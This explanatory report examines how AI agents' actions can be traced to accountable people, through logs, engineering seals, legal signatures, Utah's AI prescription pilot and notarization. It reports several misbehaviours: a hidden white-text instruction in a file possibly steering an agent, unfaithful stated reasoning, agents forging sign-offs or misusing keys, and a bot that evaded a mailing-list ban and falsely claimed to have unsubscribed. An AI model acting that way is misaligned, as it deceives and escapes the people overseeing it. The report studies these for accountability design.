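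The session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and gave half an hour, the longest slot, to an open discussion of scope and the charter. Kühlewind's own talk had an item on "Privacy & Scope". The agenda shows what the organisers expected people to argue about, but not how the room responded. A show of hands would not have settled the matter, because participants have to confirm any consensus on the mailing list, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) for a similar session in July.

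Flanagan, whose privacy objection arose from the November meetings, thinks deciding what information to pass along will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Commission's 2021 proposal also said that logging must follow recognised standards. Sharif's draft repeats that wording, but it is not in the final Act.

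The Act does not generally require these logs to name a responsible person. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 for most high-risk systems and still have no record of who approved an action.

Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Ana's wall began to lean after a year, by which time her firm could lawfully have deleted all its logs if six months were the only rule. Her agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, since preparing a permit for a garden wall is not on the Act's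 list of high-risk uses.

The Act originally applied these logging duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, the date in Sharif's draft. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

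### Missing and false records

A hash chain shows that nobody altered the records it contains. It cannot reveal an action that an agent never recorded, and somebody can delete entries from the end without breaking the chain, as with HDP's delegation chains. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that contains a hash of the whole session, so that a missing one is a warning sign. But the closing record is optional, and it could be missing either because the agent crashed or because a firm deleted the final hour of records.

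Records from other organisations are the best defence against omissions. If the city has a record of a filing and the firm has none, the investigator knows that something is missing. This works only for actions that reach an outside service. The calculation sheet, for example, is recorded only in the firm's own file storage. Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept that their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record the actions it observes.

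It also can't deal with operators who collude across all the roles. If Ana's firm runs the agents, the recorder and the log, it can produce a complete and consistent history of events that never happened. An independent transparency log makes this much harder, mainly because the firm can't change the record to suit later events once a receipt exists. To blame Ana for the wrong angle, the firm would have had to register a false record on the day of the filing, before anyone knew that the wall would lean. People lie less often in advance than after an accident, so prompt registration is valuable even when the firm writes its own records.

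Delays weaken this protection. Kühlewind and Birkholz want consequential records registered before they leave the firm's systems, or "as soon as network conditions permit". A firm could use that exception to see how things turn out before registering a record. A safer rule would have the city refuse a filing unless Ana's approval arrives with a receipt. Where the stakes justify it, Kühlewind and Birkholz also advise using several transparency services and checking that they agree, rather than relying on one.

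### Sensitive content

A useful record of Ana's project may contain her client's address, the firm's prices and every instruction she typed. An append-only log would keep all this for as long as the log exists, so both drafts put hashes in the log and let the content be stored elsewhere. The firm can hold the content under its own access rules and show it to an investigator, who checks it against the hash.

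Hashing a value doesn't hide it if there are few enough possibilities to try them all. If an investigator knows how the software writes a friction angle, she can hash every whole number from 0 to 90 and see which one matches the recorded hash. This would help her here, but an outsider could recover a price or a birth date the same way. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing it prevents such guessing, as long as the random value stays secret.

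Even a log of only well-protected hashes shows that something happened at a certain time. The audit context reveals more, including the approximate size of a job and the earlier agents that took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves the firm. An auditor could then ask the firm to decode it. This protects the client, but the investigator again needs the firm's cooperation.

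Deletion creates a similar problem. EU data protection law sometimes entitles people to have their data erased. Sharif would replace the content of a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the chain intact and shows that a record existed, but nobody could then check what it contained. If the firm erases Ana's instructions after six months, nobody can tell from the remaining hash whether she told the agent to use 28 degrees. The firm should therefore restrict who can read the content and keep it for as long as someone could bring a claim over the wall, which may be many years.

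Sharif's format protects privacy too strongly to ensure accountability. When a person overrides an agent, the format can record who did it, but the field is optional and should contain a pseudonym or a role instead of a name. Unless the firm also keeps a protected list matching pseudonyms to people, it can't use the record to trace the decision to a person.

### An agent's stated reasons

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Sharif's format can store a hash of this text along with the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. The hash lets an investigator confirm that the agent produced this explanation at the time and that nobody rewrote it later, but not that the explanation is true.

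In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't tell from a single log entry whether the stated reason was the real one.

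If the calculation agent wrote "using the friction angle from the soil report", it may have misread the report, followed a hidden instruction in it, or never opened it. The investigator can learn more by rerunning the same version of the agent on the same files many times. If it usually writes 38, but stops doing so after she removes a line of white text from the report, that line is probably the cause. She can only run this test if the firm kept the original files and recorded which model the agent used, a field that Sharif leaves optional.

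## What engineers, lawyers, doctors and software maintainers must do before they sign

Ana's signature and the firm's logs can show that she approved a package containing the wrong friction angle, but not whether she had done what an engineer must do before sealing a drawing. Professions worked out their members' duties before signing long before agents existed, and several have since explained how those duties apply to AI.

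### Responsible charge

In the United States, each state licenses its own engineers, and an engineer's seal on a drawing shows the public that a licensed person answers for it. The law also requires that person to have been in responsible charge, with direct control and personal knowledge of the work. In North Carolina, for example, an engineer may not seal any document without having been in responsible charge of it, so sealing a stranger's design breaks the rule even if the design has no errors.

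An engineer's seal differs from most signatures. Someone who signs a contract can adopt words that another person wrote, but an engineer who seals a document also makes a claim about how the work was done. If that claim is false, checking the work afterwards cannot make it true.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) applies the rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. For Ana's wall, the guidelines would mean the following:

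- **Competence.** She should not use AI on a project unless she already has the education and experience to do that kind of work.
- **Inputs.** She gives the AI only data that she has verified, and nobody changes the data without her knowledge.
- **Control during the work.** She supervises the work in progress as well as the final product, with authority to change or reject either.
- **Independent reproduction.** She must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.
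- **Records.** She keeps the inputs, outputs and checks, and can answer questions about the engineering decisions.

Ana could reproduce the main calculation by hand. A standard formula for a simple wall holding back dry, level soil gives the ratio of the soil's sideways pressure to its downward pressure:

K = tan²(45° − φ/2)

Here φ is the friction angle. If the wall is H feet high and the soil weighs γ pounds per cubic foot, the soil pushes on each foot of the wall's length with a force of ½KγH². For a 10-foot wall and soil weighing 120 pounds per cubic foot, the results are:

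| Friction angle | K | Force per foot of wall |
|---|---|---|
| 38° (agent's sheet) | 0.238 | 1,427 pounds |
| 28° (soil report) | 0.361 | 2,166 pounds |

The real force is about 52 percent greater than the one the agent designed for. But if Ana takes the 38 from the agent's sheet, her calculation will also give 1,427 pounds, and she will wrongly conclude that the agent was right. She can catch the error only by checking the soil report, so the requirement to verify inputs matters as much as the one to reproduce the output.

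The requirement on inputs is hard to apply to a team of agents. Ana's orchestrator passes the soil report from one sub-agent to another without telling her. On a strict reading, she would have to know about every hand-off that changes the data an agent receives, which is impractical when agents make hundreds of tool calls. It would be more workable for the orchestrator to stop before the calculations and ask Ana to confirm the few figures the design depends on, such as the friction angle and the wall height. That would add one approval, at the point where she could most easily have caught the mistake.

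When an engineer falls short, the board can also restrict the areas in which they practise, require more education or make them retake an examination, according to a training presentation by the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026).

### The engineer who used AI twice

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on individual cases. One opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer whose mentor used to review A's drafts but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, along with plans for modifying the groundwater infrastructure at a site that A has observed for more than a year. Engineer A uses an unfamiliar AI program to draft the report and AI-assisted drafting tools to produce the plans.

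A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for the wording online to make sure it isn't copied. A gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments for site conditions. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The ethics board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. A was competent and had checked the text properly, but had given the client's private information to the program without permission and had left out technical citations.
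2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them was.
3. A had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, unless their contract required it, although the board favoured openness when AI plays a substantial role.

To explain what A should have done, the board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and understand the results before accepting them. The board also cited two of its earlier cases. In 1990 it had allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design. In 1998 it considered an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that people who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking on "Highways". The board found that offering design services on that basis was unethical.

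The board did not say whether a thorough review of the finished plans would have been enough. It quoted NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing finished documents is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing them. But it accepted A's report mainly because A reviewed it afterwards, though A had also gathered the information and refined the prompts. Ana can carefully review a finished package, but she would find it much harder to take part in work that three agents complete in twenty minutes. NSPE's definition suggests that she must find a way to take part.

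Some of the board's other reasoning is weaker. It treated uploading the client's information to "open-source" software as nearly the same as publishing it. But "open-source" describes the licence on a program's code, and an engineer can run one on an office computer without disclosing anything. The board also wrote that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but then concluded that A had no duty to disclose it.

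### Doubts in Florida

Zana Raybon, executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. She doesn't answer directly, but says that under Florida law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work.

The answer probably depends on the task. Ana can check whether a wall is strong enough without knowing how the agent produced the design. If the agent considered a thousand layouts and showed her one, she can check that layout, but she can't say why it was better than the others. An engineer who had directed the design could normally explain that choice.

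The industry broadly agrees that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work however they use AI. Every group interviewed for the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) held this view. The 21 interviewees included engineering executives, clients, insurers, lawyers, software vendors and licensing officials. The institute chose them for their experience and did not try to measure opinion across the profession. The interviews also show only whom the participants would hold responsible, not how carefully engineers check AI's work in practice.

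### Copied seals

A seal on a drawing is often just an image, so anyone who has a sealed drawing can copy the seal onto another. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* reports a significant increase in misuse. In one case, somebody misused three engineers' seals on design work sold through an online freelance platform, and investigators traced the culprit to Bangladesh. In another, a person claiming to be a professional engineer lived in Ukraine and had no Maryland licence.

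People often discover these forgeries when a property owner or building official contacts the engineer named on the seal. The Maryland board therefore recommends a set procedure for confirming with engineers that they were involved, as well as digital signatures. A digital signature is much harder to forge, but it helps only if the permit office checks it, because the seal on a printed drawing looks the same whether or not the file was digitally signed.

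Agents make it easier to copy a seal. If Ana's calculation agent can read a folder of her old sealed drawings, it has everything it needs to put her seal on a new one. James Gonzalez, who chairs the Florida board, advises engineers not to share editable sealed files. He also tells them to lock up physical seals, limit staff access to them, protect digital signatures with passwords and search periodically for unauthorised uses of their name.

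Gonzalez says that engineers are typically not responsible for work done under a stolen seal if they did not authorise its use and were not involved. That would protect Ana if a stranger copied her seal. Her responsibility would be much less clear if she had given an agent access to her signing key for one project and the agent had used it on another, because she would have authorised some use of the key.

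### Lawyers

In US federal courts, a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every written motion. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a motion certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. They must first make an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances".

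Rule 11 therefore requires the lawyer to know the work, but not to control its preparation. A lawyer who has properly checked a stranger's brief can sign it, but an engineer in North Carolina could not sign a stranger's drawing even after checking it.

The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because states set the binding rules for lawyers. The committee concluded that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but that lawyers must check the citations in anything they submit to a court. It also said that law firm managers should set clear policies on AI and train their staff.

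By then, a judge had already penalised a signatory for not checking a filing, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and the filing he prepared cited several court decisions it had invented. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read any of the decisions it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

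The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. It grew from about 120 cases in May 2025 to more than 500 by November and has kept growing since. Many involve people who represented themselves, but many others involve lawyers.

Courts have responded with larger fines and other penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama wrote that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although two of them had not inserted the false citations themselves.

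These cases are good evidence that a signature helps courts assign blame. The judge in *Mata* knew immediately whom to question, and LoDuca could not excuse himself by saying that a colleague had done the research.

They are weaker evidence about whether signing prevents errors. The database includes only failures, so it doesn't count the lawyers who caught an invented case because they were about to sign. AI use also grew quickly over the same period, which would have increased the number of failures even if lawyers had become more careful. Still, an invented citation is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look up the case in a minute. If having to sign doesn't reliably make lawyers do that, Ana's client should not assume from her seal that she checked 38 against the soil report.

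Penalties sometimes fall on firms rather than individuals. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI was involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. A court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but declined to penalise any of the lawyers individually. Several people had handled the brief, much as several agents handle a permit package, and each person could have assumed that somebody else had checked it.

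### Prescriptions without an accountable prescriber

Doctors and other licensed clinicians normally take responsibility for prescriptions by signing them. Utah is testing software that authorises some prescriptions instead. State and federal laws do not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the state had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human.

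In the first pilot, software from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

A patient proves their identity and photographs their pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription network for more recent prescriptions, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and applies clinical guidelines. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can ask a doctor at the company to review it. The original list of 192 drugs excluded controlled substances, and the state has since had one drug removed.

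A clinician's name may still appear on the renewal, but under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a clinician who is only the "named prescriber" and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. This removes one of the main consequences a named clinician would normally face. Patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company must log every decision for review. A harmed patient can therefore trace the decision to a company, but possibly not to any clinician who made it.

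Doctors withdraw from individual decisions in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

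The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so doctors were still authorising every renewal. The agreement was for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, about two weeks before the end of the original term.

Fierce Healthcare also reported that, in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor then reviewed the request. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

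The second figure is less informative than the 91 percent, because only renewals that the first doctor had questioned received a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. The 91 percent shows that doctors who had to authorise each renewal asked for more information in about one case in eleven. After phase 1, such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

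The second doctor usually thought the request for more information was unnecessary, which supports the view that the software is about as reliable as its reviewers. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and described the system as generally overcautious. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found ways a malicious user might exploit the system.

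Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, the signature that the pilot removes may have involved little examination. But doctors have at least some reason to check before they sign, because they can lose their licences if they don't.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. The two sides have since formed a working group. The complaint matters for accountability because the state had suspended part of the disciplinary system for doctors without consulting the doctors who advise on it.

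Later pilots have stricter conditions in some respects. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98 percent agreement from doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's proposal lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's figures from its first five months would fall short of Legion's first threshold, even after the second review.

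Utah also moved beyond renewals in October, when it approved software from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under a doctor's oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. One of its long-term ideas is to license AI systems much as it licenses doctors, with training, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. But a regulator can only suspend software, and the threat of suspension doesn't deter software as it does a doctor with a career to protect.

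It is also unclear who would pay for a harmful renewal. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet brought them a case. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. That insurance may compensate a patient, but it does not identify anyone who should have known the renewal was unsafe.

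### Software maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to Linux, the free operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers. Each change must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name and email address. With this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence.

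The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

The duty to review goes beyond the certificate, which covers the right to submit the code but not whether it works. Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line to disclose an AI's help, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting where the kernel's maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every change.

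A sign-off is plain text, so an agent can type anyone's name in it. Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write the policy down, did not commit to enforcing it. The rules for finding and fixing bugs offer a better safeguard by forbidding the assistant to send anything itself. If a person sends every change, an agent can prepare a false sign-off but can't submit it alone. Developers can enforce this rule by not giving the agent access to their email.

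The same rules require the agent to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, test its fix, and state clearly what it could not build or verify. Ana's agents could do the same. If the calculation agent had to list every figure it had not checked against its source, she would know where to start her review.

Some groups exclude agents altogether. A digital credentials group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had banned bots from its mailing list, but one got past the ban and began replying to many messages, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). A member asked the bot by email to unsubscribe. It falsely replied that it had, and the group's chairs had to remove it with help from W3C staff.

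The chairs then repeated that only humans may post and that everything members write must be their own. The rules are meant to let readers attribute every message to an individual. The ban covers only the mailing list, and the attendance list for the same meeting includes an automated notetaker. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a member can paste an agent's text into an email. The chairs were still deciding how much help from language models to allow, partly because some members use these models to write in English as a second language.

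### Five tests

These rules suggest five tests of whether a signature should count as a person's acceptance of responsibility:

- **Verified identity:** the signatory is the person named.
- **Competence:** they are qualified for this kind of work.
- **Knowledge of the work:** they understand what they are signing and have checked it.
- **Control while it is done:** they could direct, change or stop the work before it was finished, and were involved enough to do so.
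- **Sole custody of the seal:** nobody else, including an agent, can apply their signature.

Engineering boards expect engineers to meet all five tests. Courts do not require a lawyer to have controlled the drafting. The Linux project requires no professional licence and relies on other developers to expose incompetent work in review. Utah's agreement lets a named prescriber fail the tests of knowledge and control without facing discipline.

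The table compares the tests with the technologies that could tie Ana's agents to her.

| Test | Credentials | Delegation chains | Signed approvals | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Yes, if the identity check was sound | Carry her identity from one agent to the next | Yes, if she alone controls the key | Show which credential somebody used |
| Competence | Can show a current licence, but not skill at this task | No | No | Can show past work, which somebody must judge |
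| Knowledge of the work | No | No | Show which version she adopted, not whether she understood it | Can show that she never opened a file, not that she understood it |
| Control while it is done | Let her firm shut an agent out | Limit what each agent may do | Only at the points where the agents must stop for her | Can show her corrections and instructions |
| Sole custody of the seal | Strong, if a hardware device holds her key | Help, because agents don't need her key | Strong, if each one needs her action on a separate device | Can reveal a use she did not make |

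The technology works best for identity and custody, which both concern who holds a key. A hardware key would have stopped the forgers in Maryland's cases if permit offices had checked signatures and rejected copied images. But Ana could still lend an assistant her device and its PIN. No signature would reveal that, so custody depends partly on her behaviour.

Competence depends mainly on institutions. The city can check the licensing board's register at each filing, but a licence covers a broad field and would not show that Ana had ever designed a wall for this kind of soil.

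What a signatory knew is the hardest to establish. At the W3C meeting, engineers from the identity company Vouched demonstrated a system that blocked an agent from checking out until its user approved the request on a consent screen. It then created a signed credential and a record of each action. These are good evidence that somebody clicked "approve" for an agent with stated permissions, but they don't show what that person understood. LoDuca's signature showed just as well that he had adopted a filing, yet he had not read its sources. Somebody has to ask signatories what they knew, which is why North Carolina's board expects engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions.

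Most current designs could do more to help signatories control agents' work. Delegation chains limit what agents may do, but an engineer in responsible charge also directs them. A log showing that Ana had confirmed the soil figures before the calculations began, rejected a first design and asked for a thicker base would be strong evidence that she was in responsible charge. The records of her project show only one request at 09:05 and one approval at 15:40. Under NSPE's definition, unless she took part in some way that the logs missed, she should not have sealed the drawings, even if the friction angle had been right.

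## Notarial acts and the law of electronic signatures

A permit clerk who receives Ana's signature did not see her sign. For some documents, such as property deeds and sworn statements, the law adds a notary to witness the signing. Suppose the city wants Ana to swear that the retaining wall's drawings use the figures in the soil report. She believes they do, but the drawings use a friction angle of 38 degrees and the report gives 28.

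### What a notary certifies

In the United States, a notary public is a person whom a state commissions to witness signatures and oaths. The Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026) define five notarial acts:

| Act | What the notary certifies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | An identified person admitted, in the notary's presence, to having signed voluntarily |
| Jurat | An identified person swore that the document is true and signed it voluntarily in the notary's presence |
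| Signature witnessing | An identified person signed in the notary's presence |
| Copy certification | A photocopy matches the original |
| Oath or affirmation | A person made a vow in the notary's presence, on penalty of perjury |

Ana's statement needs a jurat, so she must sign it in front of the notary. If it needed only an acknowledgment, she could have signed it the day before.

The uniform notary law in the Washington State Department of Licensing's *Washington laws and rules* bars notaries from notarizing their own signatures or acting on a document that directly benefits them or their spouse. Notaries may refuse to act if they doubt that the signer is competent or is signing knowingly and voluntarily. They may sign the certificate, which states what took place, only after the notarial act is complete.

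The notary doesn't check whether the document is true. California requires every certificate of acknowledgment to carry a boxed notice that the notary "verifies only the identity of the individual who signed", as worded on the California Secretary of State website. Ana's notary will therefore not open the soil report, and the jurat will be valid even though Ana's statement is false.

The oath does expose Ana to prosecution for perjury. California's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true like one they know to be false. An honest mistake is still a defence, which would probably protect Ana because she trusted her agent. The rule better fits people who swear without any idea whether a statement is true, such as those who rubber-stamp what they sign.

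In Germany, France and most of Latin America, a notary is a specialised lawyer who holds a public office and usually drafts the document. A German notary must find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences, and read the document aloud to them before they sign. Washington State forbids its notaries to draft legal documents or give legal advice, unless they are also lawyers. It also restricts their use of the title "notario", which could lead people from Latin America to expect a lawyer.

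The German procedure serves Fuller's cautionary function much better, because it is hard to sign a contract by reflex after someone has read it to you and explained it. But even a German notary would not redo the calculations for the wall.

### A remote notarization, step by step

Virginia let notaries work over the internet in 2011, and by 2023, 45 states and Washington, D.C., had authorised this in some form, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Notaries public* (2026). If Ana swore her statement before a remote notary in Utah, the session would go roughly like this:

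1. **Identity.** Unless the notary knows her personally, Ana sends an image of her passport or other official identification. A third party then makes a second check, either by asking questions about her personal history or by analysing biometric data such as her face.
2. **Appearance.** Ana and the notary talk over live video. The notary must be in Utah, but Ana can be elsewhere.
3. **Willingness.** The notary judges from the conversation whether she understands what she is doing and is doing it freely.
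4. **The document.** The notary confirms that the file on their screen is the one Ana is signing.
5. **Oath and signature.** Ana swears that the statement is true and signs it.
6. **Certificate.** The notary completes the certificate and attaches an electronic signature and seal in a way that reveals any later change to the document.
7. **Recording and journal.** The notary saves the video and makes a journal entry at the time of the act. It includes the time, the type of act, the document's title, Ana's name and address, and how the notary identified her.

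The third and fourth steps come from the Uniform Law Commission's *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2021), a model text for states. The commission explains that video must be live so that the notary can assess the signer's competence and willingness. It suggests using a secure electronic signature tied to the document to confirm that the notary and signer have the same file. The hash in Ana's signed approval serves the same purpose.

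Utah notaries must retain their journals for ten years. Those commissioned on or after 6 May 2026 must also keep a journal for in-person work, which used to be optional, and record each refusal and the reason for it.

California passed a law on online notarization in 2023, but its notaries can't use it until the state finishes the supporting technology, which is due by 2030. The state senate committee questions how long a video call can stand in for meeting in person, because software can already put another person's face on a caller in real time. The second identity check helps, but an impostor who has stolen Ana's documents may also know the answers to the questions.

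### Where an agent could stand

An agent can do much of the preparation, such as drafting Ana's statement, booking the session, uploading the file and looking for mistakes. The National Notary Association's *NNA and Notary officials discuss deed fraud, new laws and other issues* (2026) reports that state offices reject many documents over basic errors, such as missing dates or a notary's own name where the signer's should be. Software could easily catch these errors. AI is less reliable on the rules for notarization. The association's *Conference discusses AI, notarization errors and disability laws affecting Notaries in 2025* (2025) reports that, according to several states, people had relied on wrong answers from AI about notary procedures.

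An AI agent can't appear before a notary for Ana. Utah defines presence as an "individual" being in the room or on a live call. Washington's law counts companies as "persons" but still requires an individual to appear. When a company signs a deed, a human appears and declares that they have authority to sign for it. An A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, would likewise have to send a human.

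An oath works by exposing the person who takes it to punishment for lying. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent for perjury, and a signatory can't have an agent swear in their name.

**Acting under a power of attorney.** A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them, for instance to sell a house. Many states have adopted a uniform act that requires the holder to be a "person", meaning an individual or an organisation, which excludes software. Ana could still write a power of attorney that names her filing agent, and a notary might well notarize it, because the notary certifies only that she signed it willingly. Even with a genuine notary's seal, the document would appoint nobody. At most, it would be evidence that she had given the agent a standing authorisation.

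Ana could give the power to a colleague instead. He could use agents to prepare the papers, but he would have to appear himself and declare his authority. Even he generally couldn't swear to what Ana knows.

Washington allows a person to direct another individual to sign their name in one case, when the person is physically unable to sign. The notary then writes on the document who signed and at whose direction. The rule covers only human helpers, but it is a good model for disclosing an AI agent's part in a signature.

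The officials who commission notaries have started to discuss AI. In January, slides for a meeting of the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2026) warned that AI could compromise a notary's personal judgement and that existing laws may not adequately address its role. They recommended clear regulations, training and human oversight, but did not say which parts of a notarial act software may perform. Whether it may do tasks such as checking identity documents is therefore still open, but Utah's and Washington's definitions already rule out an AI agent as either the signer or the notary.

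### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Most of what Ana's agents do doesn't need a notary. When the soil data agent buys borehole report 7, the seller mainly wants to know whether it has a binding contract with Ana or her firm.

Two US laws answered much of this question for simpler programs: the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent", which the U.S. Code's *§ 7006. Definitions* defines, in essence, as a program or similar automated tool that can start a transaction or answer an electronic message without a person reviewing each step at the time. This definition covers AI agents as well as simple scripts, such as one that reorders printer paper.

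Under Ohio's version of UETA (Trellis, *Automated transaction contracts terms*), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Under E-SIGN, similarly, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

Under that condition, the seller must prove the link to Ana. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets anyone prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Ana's delegation chain and signed mandate would be strong evidence, even though neither law mentions them.

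The UN's trade law commission went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for countries that want to enact it. The model law treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own and has these main rules:

- A contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did.
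- If the parties have agreed how to attribute a system's actions, that agreement applies between them. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
- That person can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.
- Attribution doesn't settle liability, which depends on other law.

To decide who "used" the system, a court could consider who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action. The rule is sensible for trade, because sellers can't investigate what every buyer knew. But it doesn't meet the design goal of tracing each action to a named person who knew of it and could have stopped it. The user may also be a company, so the rule may bind Ana's firm without identifying anyone inside it.

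An optional article covers unexpected actions. Suppose the soil data agent confuses dollars with cents and offers $42,000 for the $420 report. The offer still counts as Ana's, but the seller can't rely on it if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If the agent had overpaid by $20, the sale would probably stand.

This protection may shrink as people learn how agents fail. Once it is well known that agents confuse dollars with cents, Ana will have a harder time arguing that she could not reasonably have expected the error.

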